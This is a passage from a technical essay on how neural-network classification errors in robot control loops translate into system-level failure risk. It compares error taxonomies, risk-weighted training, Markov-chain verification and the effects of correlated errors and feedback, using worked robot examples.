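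In one comparison, the error rate seems to be a poor guide to false switches. The gesture network with mild adversarial training made four to five times as many validation mistakes as the one with ordinary training, yet each caused two false switches. The extra mistakes may have been harmless, for instance because the network missed commands or repeated ones already in force. But with so few false switches, the equal counts could easily be due to chance. If false switches had risen in proportion to validation mistakes, the adversarially trained network would still have caused no more than half of the four about 15% of the time.

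The count of false switches also leaves out commands that the network missed. A gesture network that classified every image as "idle" would have a count of zero, even though nobody could start the robot.

Comparing gestures with steering does not isolate the kind of error either, because the networks, their training and the scoring also differed. The supposedly transient errors came from a network that used camera images to switch modes and had been adversarially trained on small changes to images. The supposedly conditional errors came from a network that used laser data to steer in every cycle and had been trained on large safety domains. A fairer test would compare two networks on the same task, with equal error rates but different patterns of mistakes.

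Lechner and colleagues did not return to the three kinds of error in their follow-up. They judged networks by whether the networks reached the accuracy that the first robot seemed to need, and they counted crashes in a driving simulator in summer, winter, autumn and at night. These conditions are easy to describe, so the crash counts come close to measuring conditional errors, though the paper does not use that term.

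### Other ways to classify errors

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, instead sorts the errors a network can make inside a control loop into three kinds, by the stage at which they arise.

The first, closed-loop identification error, arises while engineers collect training data. An unstable machine, such as a walking robot, already needs a working controller at this stage to keep it from falling over. That controller reacts to random disturbances, so its commands become correlated with them, and the network learns some of the noise as if it were part of the machine's behaviour. The second, action error, arises when engineers freeze the trained network and use it. The network's commands take the machine into states that differ from those in the training data, where the network performs worse. The third, tracking error, is the gap that remains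 when the network keeps learning during operation, because the best settings change with the machine's state.

Lippi tested this on a simulated joint, like those in an exoskeleton, that gets stiffer as it bends. A simple controller first moved the joint through small swings of 0.3 radians, where the extra stiffness hardly shows, and a network with eight hidden units learned from 150 samples. The controller and network then had to follow much larger swings. With the network frozen, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 runs.

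In the 36 stable runs, the average squared error was 0.12 with the frozen network and 0.20 with the simple controller alone. These averages exclude the runs in which the frozen network failed completely, so someone who saw only the averages would prefer it. A network that kept learning reduced the error to 0.004, but one that learned too fast raised it to 19.3.

Lippi also applied a method that removes the identification error, and the frozen model still distorted the size of the swings by 48%. This supports treating action error as a separate problem. But the experiment does not show that the network's own actions caused the shift to new states. Lippi enlarged the swings between training and use, so even a network with no influence on the joint would have encountered unfamiliar states.

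Still, the idea exposes a gap in the definition of a conditional error. The definition uses average losses, which depend on how often each input occurs, and in a closed loop that depends on what the robot does. A region with a low average loss in the recordings can have a high one in use if the robot keeps returning to the part of the region where the classifier does worst. An engineer who wants to identify conditional errors therefore has to specify whether the average covers the recorded inputs or the inputs the robot encounters in use. Similarly, the bounds from imitation learning depend on whether one measures errors on the expert's states or the robot's own.

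Researchers in dependable computing usually classify the causes of errors. Avižienis and colleagues call the presumed cause of an error a fault. They distinguish permanent faults, such as a flaw in a program, from transient ones, such as a passing electrical disturbance. They also distinguish solid faults, which people can trigger again at will, from elusive ones, which depend on rare combinations of circumstances. Most design faults that remain in large software are elusive. These look much like transient physical faults from the outside, so Avižienis and colleagues group the two together as intermittent faults. If an error recurs after the system has recovered and tried again, the fault is not intermittent.

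"Transient" therefore has a different meaning here. A trained network is usually fixed, so it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. By the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, even a transient error in Lechner's sense comes from a permanent fault, and anyone who recorded the input can reproduce the error. On a moving robot, the exact input seldom recurs, so the fault seems intermittent. Transient and conditional errors then differ in how wide a range of inputs triggers the fault.

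The kind of error affects which remedies work. If radiation corrupts a calculation, a computer can usually correct the error by repeating the calculation. But if a network mislabels an image, running it again on the same image will produce the same wrong label, and so will running a second copy of the network. Avižienis and colleagues say more generally that backup systems help with solid design faults only if they are designed separately. A robot can also take a new image, which will probably get it past a transient error but not past a conditional one while it remains in the same region.

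The three schemes can describe the same event without contradiction. Suppose a team trains a gesture network without any pictures of masks, and the network then classifies a masked operator's resting posture as "enable". If this happens with most masked operators, the error is conditional. It comes from a permanent fault in the network, and it resembles Lippi's action error because it appears only when the network receives inputs outside its training data.

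These labels don't measure harm, which Avižienis and colleagues grade separately according to the failure that follows. A failure is minor if the harm it does is similar in size to the benefit of correct operation, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit. Engineers usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity. The same fault can cause the same kind of error, a false "enable", in an empty hall or while somebody is kneeling in front of the wheels, but an engineer would have to keep the second case far rarer.

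## The view that only the risk of the whole system counts

An engineer could measure how much each error, in the state where it occurs, raises the chance that the whole robot fails. The error rate is then only one input to the calculation, and sorting errors into kinds seems unnecessary.

Xu, Ganguli and colleagues make the general case for this view in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. Designers have traditionally aimed for perfect parts, such as a control program that never misses a deadline. Xu and colleagues think this is increasingly unrealistic and would rather accept imperfect parts and calculate their combined effect. For example, they propose limiting how far the machine may stray from its ideal path, because a car that always returns to its path can still swerve out of its lane on the way. They also point out that a missed deadline may matter far more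 during a critical manoeuvre than in steady motion.

The effect of a given error rate can depend on a combination of circumstances. In the simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), perception failures with the same probability reduced a fast car's safety more during free driving than at an intersection, but reduced a slow car's safety more at an intersection.

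### Training a network to avoid dangerous errors

Corso, Katz and colleagues based a training method on this view in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022). In their running example, a motor balances a pendulum upright and must never let it tilt by more than 45 degrees. A network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to set the motor's torque.

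Camera images are too varied to analyse one by one, so the method leaves them out. It replaces the camera and network with a random process that adds an error e to the true state s. The controller acts on s + e, and the pendulum moves to its next state. The resulting model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and choice. The choices are usually a robot's actions, but here they are perception errors, and the policy is the random process that generates them.

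The next step is to calculate the risk ρ(s, e), which is the expected cost if perception makes error e in state s and later errors follow the random policy. For the pendulum, the cost is the tilt at the end of a 20-step episode, and the calculation works backwards from there. Since nobody knows a new network's errors in advance, the calculation can also average over only the worst outcomes. A setting α controls how pessimistic the risk is, from the ordinary average at α = 0 to only the worst case near α = 1.

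Corso and colleagues used the risk in two ways. One was to add it to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · ρ(s, e),

where λ sets the weight of the risk. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to the right. If the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards upright. If it estimates 0, the controller does nothing. The ordinary loss is the same for both errors, but the added term penalises the second more. Some errors are inevitable, and this term steers them in the safer direction.

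The other use was to choose training data. Each state received the weight

w(s) = (highest ρ(s, e) over all errors e) − ρ(s, 0),

which is large where a mistake would make a big difference. A state in which the pendulum will fall regardless has a high risk but a low weight, so the team collected few examples there.

In the pendulum test, the new loss raised the average time to failure from 234 to 492 time steps, out of a possible 500. In a separate pendulum test with only 50 training examples, the new choice of data raised it from 152 to 500. These are the best results from five settings of α. The other settings gave 391 to 489 steps with the new loss and 273 to 438 with the new data. Performance fell when α was too high, probably because there are few states in which accuracy seems able to prevent a failure when the calculation always assumes the worst.

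The team then tested a camera system that helps an aircraft avoid others. They simulated 1,000 encounters that would each have ended in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacted. The risk calculation covered only missed aircraft, because false alarms make the system less efficient but do not affect collision risk. States with just enough time left to avoid the other aircraft received the most weight. The new loss alone reduced near mid-air collisions slightly, the new data alone reduced them by 33%, and the two together reduced them by 37%.

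The network with both changes was safer, but its average accuracy was so close to the original's that comparing accuracy alone would have given almost no reason to prefer it. On 1,000 validation images, the original network found 38% of the aircraft and the changed network found 39%. The share of detections that were correct rose from 78% to 79%.

Supporters of the error rate can reply that Corso and colleagues measured it on the wrong images. In the validation images, the aircraft's positions were spread evenly over the camera's view, while the simulated encounters were close to head-on. In one encounter that the paper shows in detail, the safer network detected the other aircraft sooner and more often. Its error rate on images from the encounters may therefore have been clearly lower than the other network's.

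The same idea can be applied while a robot is running. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), software works out which safe states could have produced the network's reading and passes the riskiest of them to the controller. A car following a lane would steer as though it were as far from the centre as the reading allows. A theorem guarantees that the car stays within its safe set as long as the network's errors never exceed the assumed limits, no matter how often the network is wrong within them.

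### From a table of mistakes to a probability of failure

Probabilistic model checking addresses how safe the finished robot is, which training against risk does not show. A program takes a model with random steps and calculates the probability that the model will ever reach a forbidden state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this method to robots with classifiers. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to each true state. Combining this table with the controller and the robot's dynamics gives a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

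For example, a hypothetical mower has three possible states: on open lawn, at the edge of a pond, or in the pond, which it cannot leave. Its classifier labels each picture "grass" or "water". The mower drives forward if the label is "grass" and turns away if it is "water". Driving forward on open lawn brings it to the edge one time in ten, and driving forward at the edge puts it in the pond. Turning away always leaves it on open lawn.

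Classifier A mistakes grass for water 9% of the time and water for grass 1% of the time. Classifier B does the reverse. On a validation set with equal numbers of grass and water pictures, both have an error rate of 5%. The Markov chains are:

| Move in one cycle | With classifier A | With classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn to edge | 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.091 | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 |
| Lawn to lawn | 0.909 | 0.901 |
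| Edge to lawn | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Edge to pond | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A mower that starts on open lawn needs at least two cycles to reach the pond. The probability that it gets there in two cycles is 0.091 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0009 with A and 0.099 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0089 with B. Over 100 cycles, the probability that it reaches the pond is about 8% with A and 56% with B.

Measuring the error rate during actual mowing would be even more misleading here. The mower spends about nine-tenths of its time on open lawn, so A would be wrong in about 8% of cycles and B in less than 2%, yet B is much more dangerous. However, A's needless turns will leave more grass uncut, and an owner who cares about that would have to account for it separately.

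In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. They sorted the outputs into five positions and three headings and built the tables from 11,108 images. They counted it as a failure if the plane strayed more than 8 metres from the centre line or pointed more than 35 degrees away from it.

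TaxiNet got the heading right in 70% of the images, but its accuracy was 96% when the plane pointed left, 67% when it pointed straight ahead and 52% when it pointed right. Its most common heading mistake was to classify a plane pointing straight ahead as pointing left. If the plane is on the centre line, the controller usually responds by turning right, and the plane can still recover. A rarer but more dangerous mistake was to classify a right-pointing plane as pointing left, which happened with 10.7% of right-pointing planes. If the network also classifies such a plane as being on the centre line, the controller turns it further right, and in the model its heading immediately exceeds 35 degrees.

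The first two steps can be calculated by hand from the published probabilities. A plane that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead has a 27% chance of turning right in the first step. If it does, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again and failing, so about 1% of runs fail this way within two steps. The plane also has a 12% chance of wrongly turning left in the first step, but this almost never leads to failure in the next step, because TaxiNet never mistook a left-pointing plane for a right-pointing one in the data.

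Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that rejects doubtful images. They extracted rules from TaxiNet that link patterns of activity inside the network to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed. Among these, heading accuracy was 76%, and the share of right-pointing planes that the network classified as pointing left fell to 4.8%. The calculated failure probabilities also fell, so in this comparison the average error rate and the risk improved together.

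### A separate table for each environment

A single table of error rates for all conditions can be wrong for every actual journey. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network classified heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. When the plane was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network classified it as pointing left in 621 dark images and correctly in only 499. In bright images, the counts were 44 and 964.

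The team built one Markov chain for each kind of lighting and calculated the risk over two stretches of 20 steps. They assumed at least a 90% probability that the plane started on the centre line and pointing straight, and used the worst starting distribution that meets this condition.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
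| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One pooled table throughout | 30.7% |

The pooled table overstates the risk in constant bright light about tenfold and understates the risk in constant darkness by nearly half. Using this table is equivalent to modelling a taxiway where the light changes at random at every step.

Combining the stretches takes only a little matrix arithmetic. For each stretch and starting state, the vector b gives the probability of failure, and the matrix A gives the probabilities of surviving and finishing in each state. The failure probabilities for two stretches in a row are b₁ + A₁b₂. The team calculates A and b once for each environment and can reuse them for stretches in any order.

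If nobody knows the order of bright and dark stretches in advance, a looser rule gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Suppose a plane that starts a stretch within certain limits fails on it with probability at most ε, and is still within those limits if it survives. Then the probability that it fails within k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Watson and colleagues found that ε = 0.306 holds for any mixture of bright and dark stretches, so the bound after five stretches is 84%. They advise caution about such high figures because their models are simplified.

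An environment can also be a piece of road. In the same paper, a simulated race car steered by laser readings had a failure probability of up to 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns, again from a nearly ideal start. With perfect perception, its controller could handle any such track. The designers could therefore consider running the car clockwise but would have to improve it before running it counterclockwise.

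### Scoring errors by the braking they cause or demand

These methods need a model of the controller, which a team may not have when it is still choosing a detector. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) instead use only recorded drives and simple mechanics to estimate how much effort an error would require from a car.

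For a phantom, an object that the detector reports but that does not exist, they calculate the braking needed to avoid hitting it:

a = (v − vₚ)² / (2[R − (v − vₚ)t]),

where v is the car's speed, vₚ the phantom's apparent speed, R its distance and t the reaction time. The false speed reduction is the average of a over the frames that call for braking, multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. If a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a motionless phantom 30 metres ahead, and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, a is about 1.9 metres per second squared. If the phantom stays at that distance for two seconds, the false speed reduction is 3.7 metres per second, or about 13 kilometres per hour.

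When the detector misses a real object, the score is the hardest braking that would have been needed at any moment during the miss. A longer miss therefore does not in itself raise the score, unlike a longer phantom detection. Another metric gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

Kaul and colleagues scored three detection systems on two large collections of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for critical braking or speed loss. On one collection, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms would have caused a third less total speed loss. On the other collection, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars and they would have caused more total speed loss.

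The scores have a serious weakness, which Kaul and colleagues acknowledge. Their test for a possible collision ignores lanes, so it includes many objects that the car would never have hit. In one collection, about 90% of the missed cars that seemed to demand critical braking were outside the car's path. The team therefore recommends the scores for finding errors to investigate, but not for certifying that a car is safe.

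Closed-loop simulation can show what an error leads to. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and distorted the information reaching the controller in about half of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantoms, delays and drifting angles all significantly increased the odds of a collision. A linear drift brought cars closer together without significantly increasing collisions. The study sorts errors into kinds, but uses simulation to determine how dangerous each kind is.

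### Errors that come in runs

The main objection to using one table is that it treats each error as independent of earlier ones. The table lists the probability of each label in each state, and the Markov chain applies that probability again in every cycle. But real errors can persist. Kaul and colleagues describe a phantom that lasted 19 seconds and a car that a detector missed for about 16 seconds.

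Suppose the mower with classifier B falls into the pond only after two wrong labels in a row at the edge. If errors are independent, the probability of a fall on one visit is 0.09², or 0.8%. If 9% of edges look like grass in every picture and the rest never do, the probability is 9%, although the confusion table is the same. When a single wrong label is enough to cause a fall, assuming independence overestimates the risk, because clustered errors affect fewer runs.

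The model of the taxiway guard has a similar problem. It assumes that each new image has a 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of earlier rejections, so ten in a row would occur about once in 30 million attempts. But if glare on the camera caused one rejection, it will probably cause the next. Corso and colleagues' method also assumes that errors depend only on the current state, and they say this limits its use with filters.

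Using a separate table for each environment partly solves this problem, because the analysis then treats darkness as lasting for a whole stretch. But it brings conditional errors back into the analysis. "Dark images" is a simple description of a region where TaxiNet is wrong much more often than elsewhere, and somebody has to identify that region before building its table, a task Watson and colleagues leave to an expert. The system-level approach can therefore omit the names for kinds of error, but it still requires information about where errors cluster.

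Even then, the model treats errors within a dark stretch as independent once the plane's state is given. A team could add memory to the Markov chain, such as a state for "the detector is missing the car ahead". Nascimento and colleagues mention several models that learn such time-correlated errors from recorded data. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on a single table, but a team can still judge errors by their effect on the whole system.

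More detailed tables need more data. In the taxiway study, the plane was far to the left in 398 images, and the network never placed it on the right. At 95% confidence, the true probability of that mistake could still be as high as 0.75%. If the team divided those images equally among five environments, each would have about 80, and the upper limit for each would rise to 3.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but they left out transitions that never occurred in their data, and the calculation was too slow for runs of more than four steps. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) instead builds a model that covers the system's possible behaviour at a chosen confidence level, so that its safety estimates are conservative.

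## When does feedback absorb a wrong classification?

A robot that gets a new label many times a second has many chances to correct a mistake. This is probably why the steering network of Lechner and colleagues completed every scenario despite its high error rate. But feedback absorbs a wrong label only if later labels are better and the robot can still recover.

### How one error fades and a constant error builds up

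Suppose a robot is following a line on the floor. Let x(k) be its distance from the line in control cycle k, and e(k) the error in what its software perceives in that cycle. A simple model of its motion is

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·e(k).

Here a is the fraction of the distance that remains after one cycle of correct control, and b converts a perception error into movement. If a is between 0 and 1, a robot that makes no errors gets closer to the line every cycle.

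If the robot is on the line and makes a single error e, its distance from the line is b·e in the next cycle, then a·b·e, then a²·b·e, so the effect of the error fades as aᵏ. If the robot makes the same error in every cycle, the effects add up to b·e·(1 + a + a² + …), and the distance approaches b·e/(1 − a).

With a = 0.9 and a push b·e of 1 cm, a single error leaves the robot 0.35 cm from the line ten cycles after the push. If the error repeats every cycle, the robot is 6.5 cm from the line after ten cycles and eventually approaches 10 cm.

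No other pattern of pushes of up to 1 cm can take the robot farther than this. If the pushes keep the same size and frequency but each goes left or right at random, they partly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) distance is only 2.3 cm. If the direction instead lasts for 20 cycles on average before it flips, the typical distance is 7.1 cm.

To see where a and b come from, suppose the controller moves the robot back by a tenth of the distance it perceives. The perceived distance is x + e, so the new distance is x − 0.1(x + e) = 0.9x − 0.1e. A misreading of 10 cm therefore pushes the robot 1 cm, and if the misreading is constant, the robot settles 10 cm from the line. Feedback moves the robot to where the perceived distance is zero, so it cannot remove a constant error in perception.

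A stronger correction would not reduce the error caused by misreadings. If the controller removed half of the perceived distance in each cycle, a constant misreading of 10 cm would still leave the robot 10 cm off. Random misreadings of 10 cm would typically leave it 5.8 cm off instead of 2.3 cm, because the controller would react more strongly to each one. The robot would, however, recover faster from a real disturbance, such as a bump in the floor.

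### Three patterns of error at the same rate

A wrong label can reverse the correction instead of only adding a push. Suppose a robot's classifier decides in each cycle whether the line is to the left or the right, and the robot then steps 2 cm towards that side. It runs at ten cycles a second and starts 1 cm from the line. With perfect labels, it steps back and forth across the line, ending each step 1 cm away.

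Now suppose the classifier has an error rate of 10% and its errors are independent. In the long run, the robot must move from 1 cm to 3 cm as often as it moves back. It moves out with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.9, so it spends one-ninth as many cycles at 3 cm as at 1 cm. The same ratio applies to 5 cm and 3 cm, and so on outwards. The robot is therefore 11 cm or more from the line in (1/9)⁵ of all cycles, or about 0.0017%.

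A second classifier makes mistakes only in a patch of glare, where it gets every label wrong. The robot spends one second out of every ten there. Ten wrong steps move it from 1 cm to 21 cm from the line, and it then needs ten correct steps to return. It is 11 cm or more from the line in 11% of cycles, about 6,500 times as often as with independent mistakes.

A third classifier has learned a decision boundary 4 cm to one side of the line. It gives the wrong side only when the robot is between the line and this boundary. If engineers test it at evenly spaced positions up to 20 cm on either side of the line, it is wrong across 4 of the 40 cm, again 10%. In use, the robot steps back and forth between 3 cm and 5 cm from the line, so it follows a path 4 cm off.

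| Pattern of mistakes | Error rate in the test | Error rate in use | Average distance from the line | Cycles at 11 cm or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 1.25 cm | 0.0017% |
| Glare for one second in ten | 10% | 10% | 3 cm | 11% |
| Boundary shifted by 4 cm | 10% | 50% | 4 cm | 0% |

The shifted boundary produces a wrong label in half of all cycles because feedback holds the robot where the classifier fails. The labels are wrong at 3 cm from the line and correct at 5 cm, but the robot never gets more than 5 cm away. Its average distance from the line is larger than with either of the other classifiers, though the classifier that fails in glare causes the largest excursions. A team driving a robot along a ledge would therefore prefer the shifted boundary. A team painting road markings might prefer the classifier that fails in glare if it could repaint the bad stretches.

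The shifted boundary would ordinarily be called a systematic error, but it is a conditional error under the strict definition of Lechner and colleagues because the network is wrong only in one strip of positions.

This robot tends to move back towards the line as long as more than half of the labels are correct at every distance, so it can tolerate a high rate of independent mistakes. If 15% of labels were wrong, roughly the error rate of Lechner's steering network, the robot would be 11 cm or more from the line in about 0.02% of cycles. That share would rise to 13% if 40% of labels were wrong.

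The real steering network's mistakes may not have been independent. Lechner and colleagues did not report how the mistakes followed one another or which labels the network confused. Many of them may have been mild, such as "left forward" in place of "forward", and a robot can tolerate mild mistakes even when they last.

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) simulated a program that had learned to cross a grid one cell at a time, avoiding traps on the way to a goal. They flipped random bits in the program's stored numbers. The flipped bits either affected a single step or stayed in memory for the whole run.

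Wan and colleagues repeated each test 1,000 times. Compared with the lasting fault, the one-step fault had a negligible effect on how often the program reached the goal. They attributed this to the program's ability to make up for one wrong move with later ones. The result fits the line-following model, but these were hardware faults, not classifier errors. A lasting fault can also corrupt many more decisions than a one-step fault, so the comparison does not hold the error rate constant.

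### Faster loops and longer commands

A faster loop shortens each wrong command. If the line-following robot runs at 20 cycles a second and keeps the same sideways speed, its steps are 1 cm long and it starts half a centimetre from the line. It must take ten net wrong steps to get 10.5 cm away. With independent errors at 10%, the robot is at least that far away in about one cycle in 3.5 billion. At ten cycles a second, it was 11 cm or more away in one cycle in 59,000.

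The extra speed doesn't help with the glare or the shifted boundary. The glare patch still lasts one second, so the robot takes 20 wrong steps of 1 cm and ends up 20 cm farther out, as before. With the shifted boundary, the robot takes smaller steps around the same wrong line.

A faster loop helps only if successive errors have different causes. A higher frame rate makes this less likely, because two images taken a twentieth of a second apart look more alike than two taken a tenth of a second apart. An engineer who doubles the frame rate and assumes that errors are still independent will overestimate the benefit.

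If a policy uses action chunks, the robot may also make decisions less often than you would expect from its control frequency. If the line-following robot plans ten steps from each picture, it still moves ten times a second but decides only once a second.

If one prediction in ten points the wrong way for the whole chunk, a tenth of all steps are still wrong, but they now come in runs of ten, even though the predictions are independent. The robot ends one chunk in nine at least 21 cm from the line. An isolated error therefore has the same effect as a patch of glare. Engineers should use the number of decisions per second to estimate how quickly a robot can correct a wrong label.

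Chunks can keep small errors from growing in a machine that settles by itself, because a long chunk limits how often the robot reacts to its own small deviations. But a long chunk delays the correction when the network has misread the whole scene, so the best length depends on which problem is more common.

### Mistakes that persist from frame to frame

Like glare, an unusual object, a dirty lens or a half-hidden pedestrian can cause errors in successive labels for as long as it stays in view. Samal, Walton and colleagues argued in *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems* (2023) that the usual assumption of independent errors is inadequate for this reason. They used a Markov chain in which missing an object in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely.

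A run of misses affects control much like a slower camera would, because the controller gets no new information about the object until the run ends. In a drone-control simulator, Samal and colleagues' model predicted control performance better than the model that assumes independent errors. This is useful evidence against the independent model, but it is limited to simulation and to missed objects.

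How long an error persists matters especially when a robot has a tracker that fills in short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes an automated car approaching a stopped one. The tracker keeps track of the stopped car through a few missed detections but drops it after nine in a row. Five more misses make a crash unavoidable. Both numbers come from the scenario's description, not a driving test, and the five is based on a physics calculation. At the ten frames a second that the paper uses elsewhere, the tracker would drop the car after 0.9 seconds and the crash would become unavoidable after 1.4.

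How often such a tracker drops a car that stays in view depends on whether the detector's misses are independent. Suppose the detector misses the car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, nine in a row will occur about once in three and a half years of continuous viewing. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the average run lasts five frames, and a run of nine will occur about every 30 seconds.

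The same uncertainty affects Salvi and colleagues' safety estimate for their car. They ran a publicly available object detector on traffic photographs, which they divided by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. In the conditions they judged suitable for driving, they estimated a rate of dangerous misses of about 23% per image, including an allowance for sampling error. They assumed the car travels at 40 kilometres an hour and meets a stopped car every 500 metres.

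To be cautious, they also assumed that every dangerous miss causes a crash, which gives a bound of about 0.0005 crashes per frame, or one every three minutes. If a crash instead requires 14 misses in a row, and the misses are independent, the same figures imply about one crash in 1,100 years. The true rate depends on how the misses cluster, which a test on single photographs can't measure.

A simple way to report clustering is to count how long errors last. *Real-time Remote Reconstruction of a Markov Source and Actuation over Wireless* (2023) does this for a machine that acts on information sent over a radio link. Its measure, the average consecutive error, uses a chain that is at 0 when the machine's information is correct and moves up by one for each consecutive time slot in which it is wrong. A companion measure penalises errors that last for several slots.

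The average of this count over all frames is 0.11 for the detector with independent misses and 0.5 for the one whose misses tend to repeat, even though both miss 10% of frames. Calculating it requires recordings with the frames in their original order, so a shuffled validation set cannot be used.

### When an error takes away the correction

In the first model, a correct controller always pulls the robot towards the line while errors push it around. Often, though, a wrong or missing label stops the controller from correcting at all, so *a* changes while the error lasts.

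*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for cruise control that keeps a car at a set distance behind another. When the software detects the car ahead, the controller corrects both the gap and the difference in speed. When detection fails, the controller has only a rough estimate of the difference in speed. It can still match the other car's speed, but any error in the gap remains. This corresponds to a = 1 in the line-following model.

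Detection switches on and off at random in their model, and each reading also contains noise. They proved a condition under which the average squared error stays within a limit. The controller does not have to reduce the error during outages, as long as it reduces the error enough between them. The condition accounts for how often outages begin and end. A second method searches for controller settings that meet the condition and keep the car close to its target.

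The team compared the resulting controller with three others: a standard car-following formula, a set of rules and a learned controller. They simulated 500 runs for each. Outages lasted a quarter of a second on average and took up about 11% of the time in the first two scenarios. All four controllers were stable behind a car at constant speed. When the car ahead kept speeding up and slowing down, the formula and the rules performed much worse.

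In the third scenario, outages took up about 43% of the time, and the car ahead again varied its speed. Only the controller designed for intermittent detection remained stable. Simulations of the others included collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds.

The average outage was no longer than before, but detection lasted only a third of a second between outages instead of two seconds, which left the controllers less time to recover. The experiment therefore shows the effect of more frequent outages, rather than longer outages at a constant error rate.

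Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the outage rates and noise levels in advance, although these can change with weather, traffic and light. The method also does not cover a constant bias in perception, and it makes the generous assumption that the controller still gets an estimate of relative speed during an outage. They justify this assumption by supposing that the car ahead holds its speed, which was not true in their second and third scenarios.

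A missed detection can still affect control after the detector finds the object again. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car whose perception briefly lost the vehicle ahead. They reported collisions in 27.3% of highway runs in which the vehicle disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average because the controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new one.

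These percentages deserve little weight. The paper does not name its simulator or detector, and several of its references do not support the statements they accompany. The results are also hard to reconcile. Emergency braking was supposed to begin when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. It began in 6.1% of the runs without added errors, yet the shortest time to collision reported for those runs is 1.6 seconds.

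The mechanism that Ganiuly and colleagues propose is still plausible. A tracker that calculates speed from changes in position needs several detections to estimate how fast a gap is closing. If it has deleted the vehicle from memory, it must collect them again, so the error still has an effect after the classification is correct again.

The surroundings can also carry a robot away from where it should be while an error lasts. Hogg (2020), in *Identifying Vessel Branching from Fluid Stresses on Microscopic Robots*, simulated proposed robots two micrometres wide that drift through tiny blood vessels and would recognise a branch from changes in fluid pressure on their surface. A robot that needs to enter a branch has only a short way to move if it recognises the branch in time, but has to travel farther and against the current if it does so too late.

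In one of Hogg's examples, the robot drifts at 189 micrometres a second near a branch, so a delay of 30 milliseconds would carry it almost three times its own width. Hogg suggests accepting more false alarms in such a case by lowering the probability threshold at which the robot decides it has reached a branch. The classifier would then make more mistakes on curved vessels, but fewer of the mistakes that are hard to correct.

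Feedback absorbs wrong classifications least well when the robot is unstable without its controller. For example, a two-wheeled balancing robot tips over unless its motors keep correcting it. If a exceeds 1, an error grows, and the robot no longer settles at a distance of b·e/(1 − a). With a = 1.1, a displacement of 1 cm grows to 2.6 cm in ten cycles and 117 cm in fifty.

A working controller brings a below 1, but a wrong label can push it back above 1. Suppose a correct label reduces the balancing robot's tilt to 0.9 of its previous value, while a wrong one multiplies it by 1.3. Three correct labels are enough to offset one wrong label. Ten wrong labels in a row multiply the tilt by almost 14, and the robot then needs 25 correct labels to return to its earlier tilt.

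If 10% of labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent, the average squared tilt changes by a factor of 0.1 × 1.3² + 0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.90 in each cycle, so it shrinks and the robot balances. But if one wrong label makes the next more likely to be wrong, the average can grow without limit. Each wrong label multiplies the squared tilt by 1.3² = 1.69, so this happens when the chance that a mistake continues is above 1/1.69, or 59%. At that threshold, a run of wrong labels lasts about 2.4 cycles on average.

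Making such runs rarer typically lets the robot balance for longer, but it does not change the threshold, because the occasional long run still dominates the average. A real robot's tilt cannot grow forever. Past some angle, its motors are too weak to bring it upright, even if every later label is correct.

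## What happens when one wrong classification triggers an action that cannot be undone?

Suppose a robot hands cups to people and opens its gripper as soon as its classifier labels a camera image "person holding cup". If the label is wrong, the cup falls and breaks, and a correct label a tenth of a second later comes too late to save it. Opening the gripper is therefore an irreversible action, meaning that no later command can restore the earlier state or complete the task safely.

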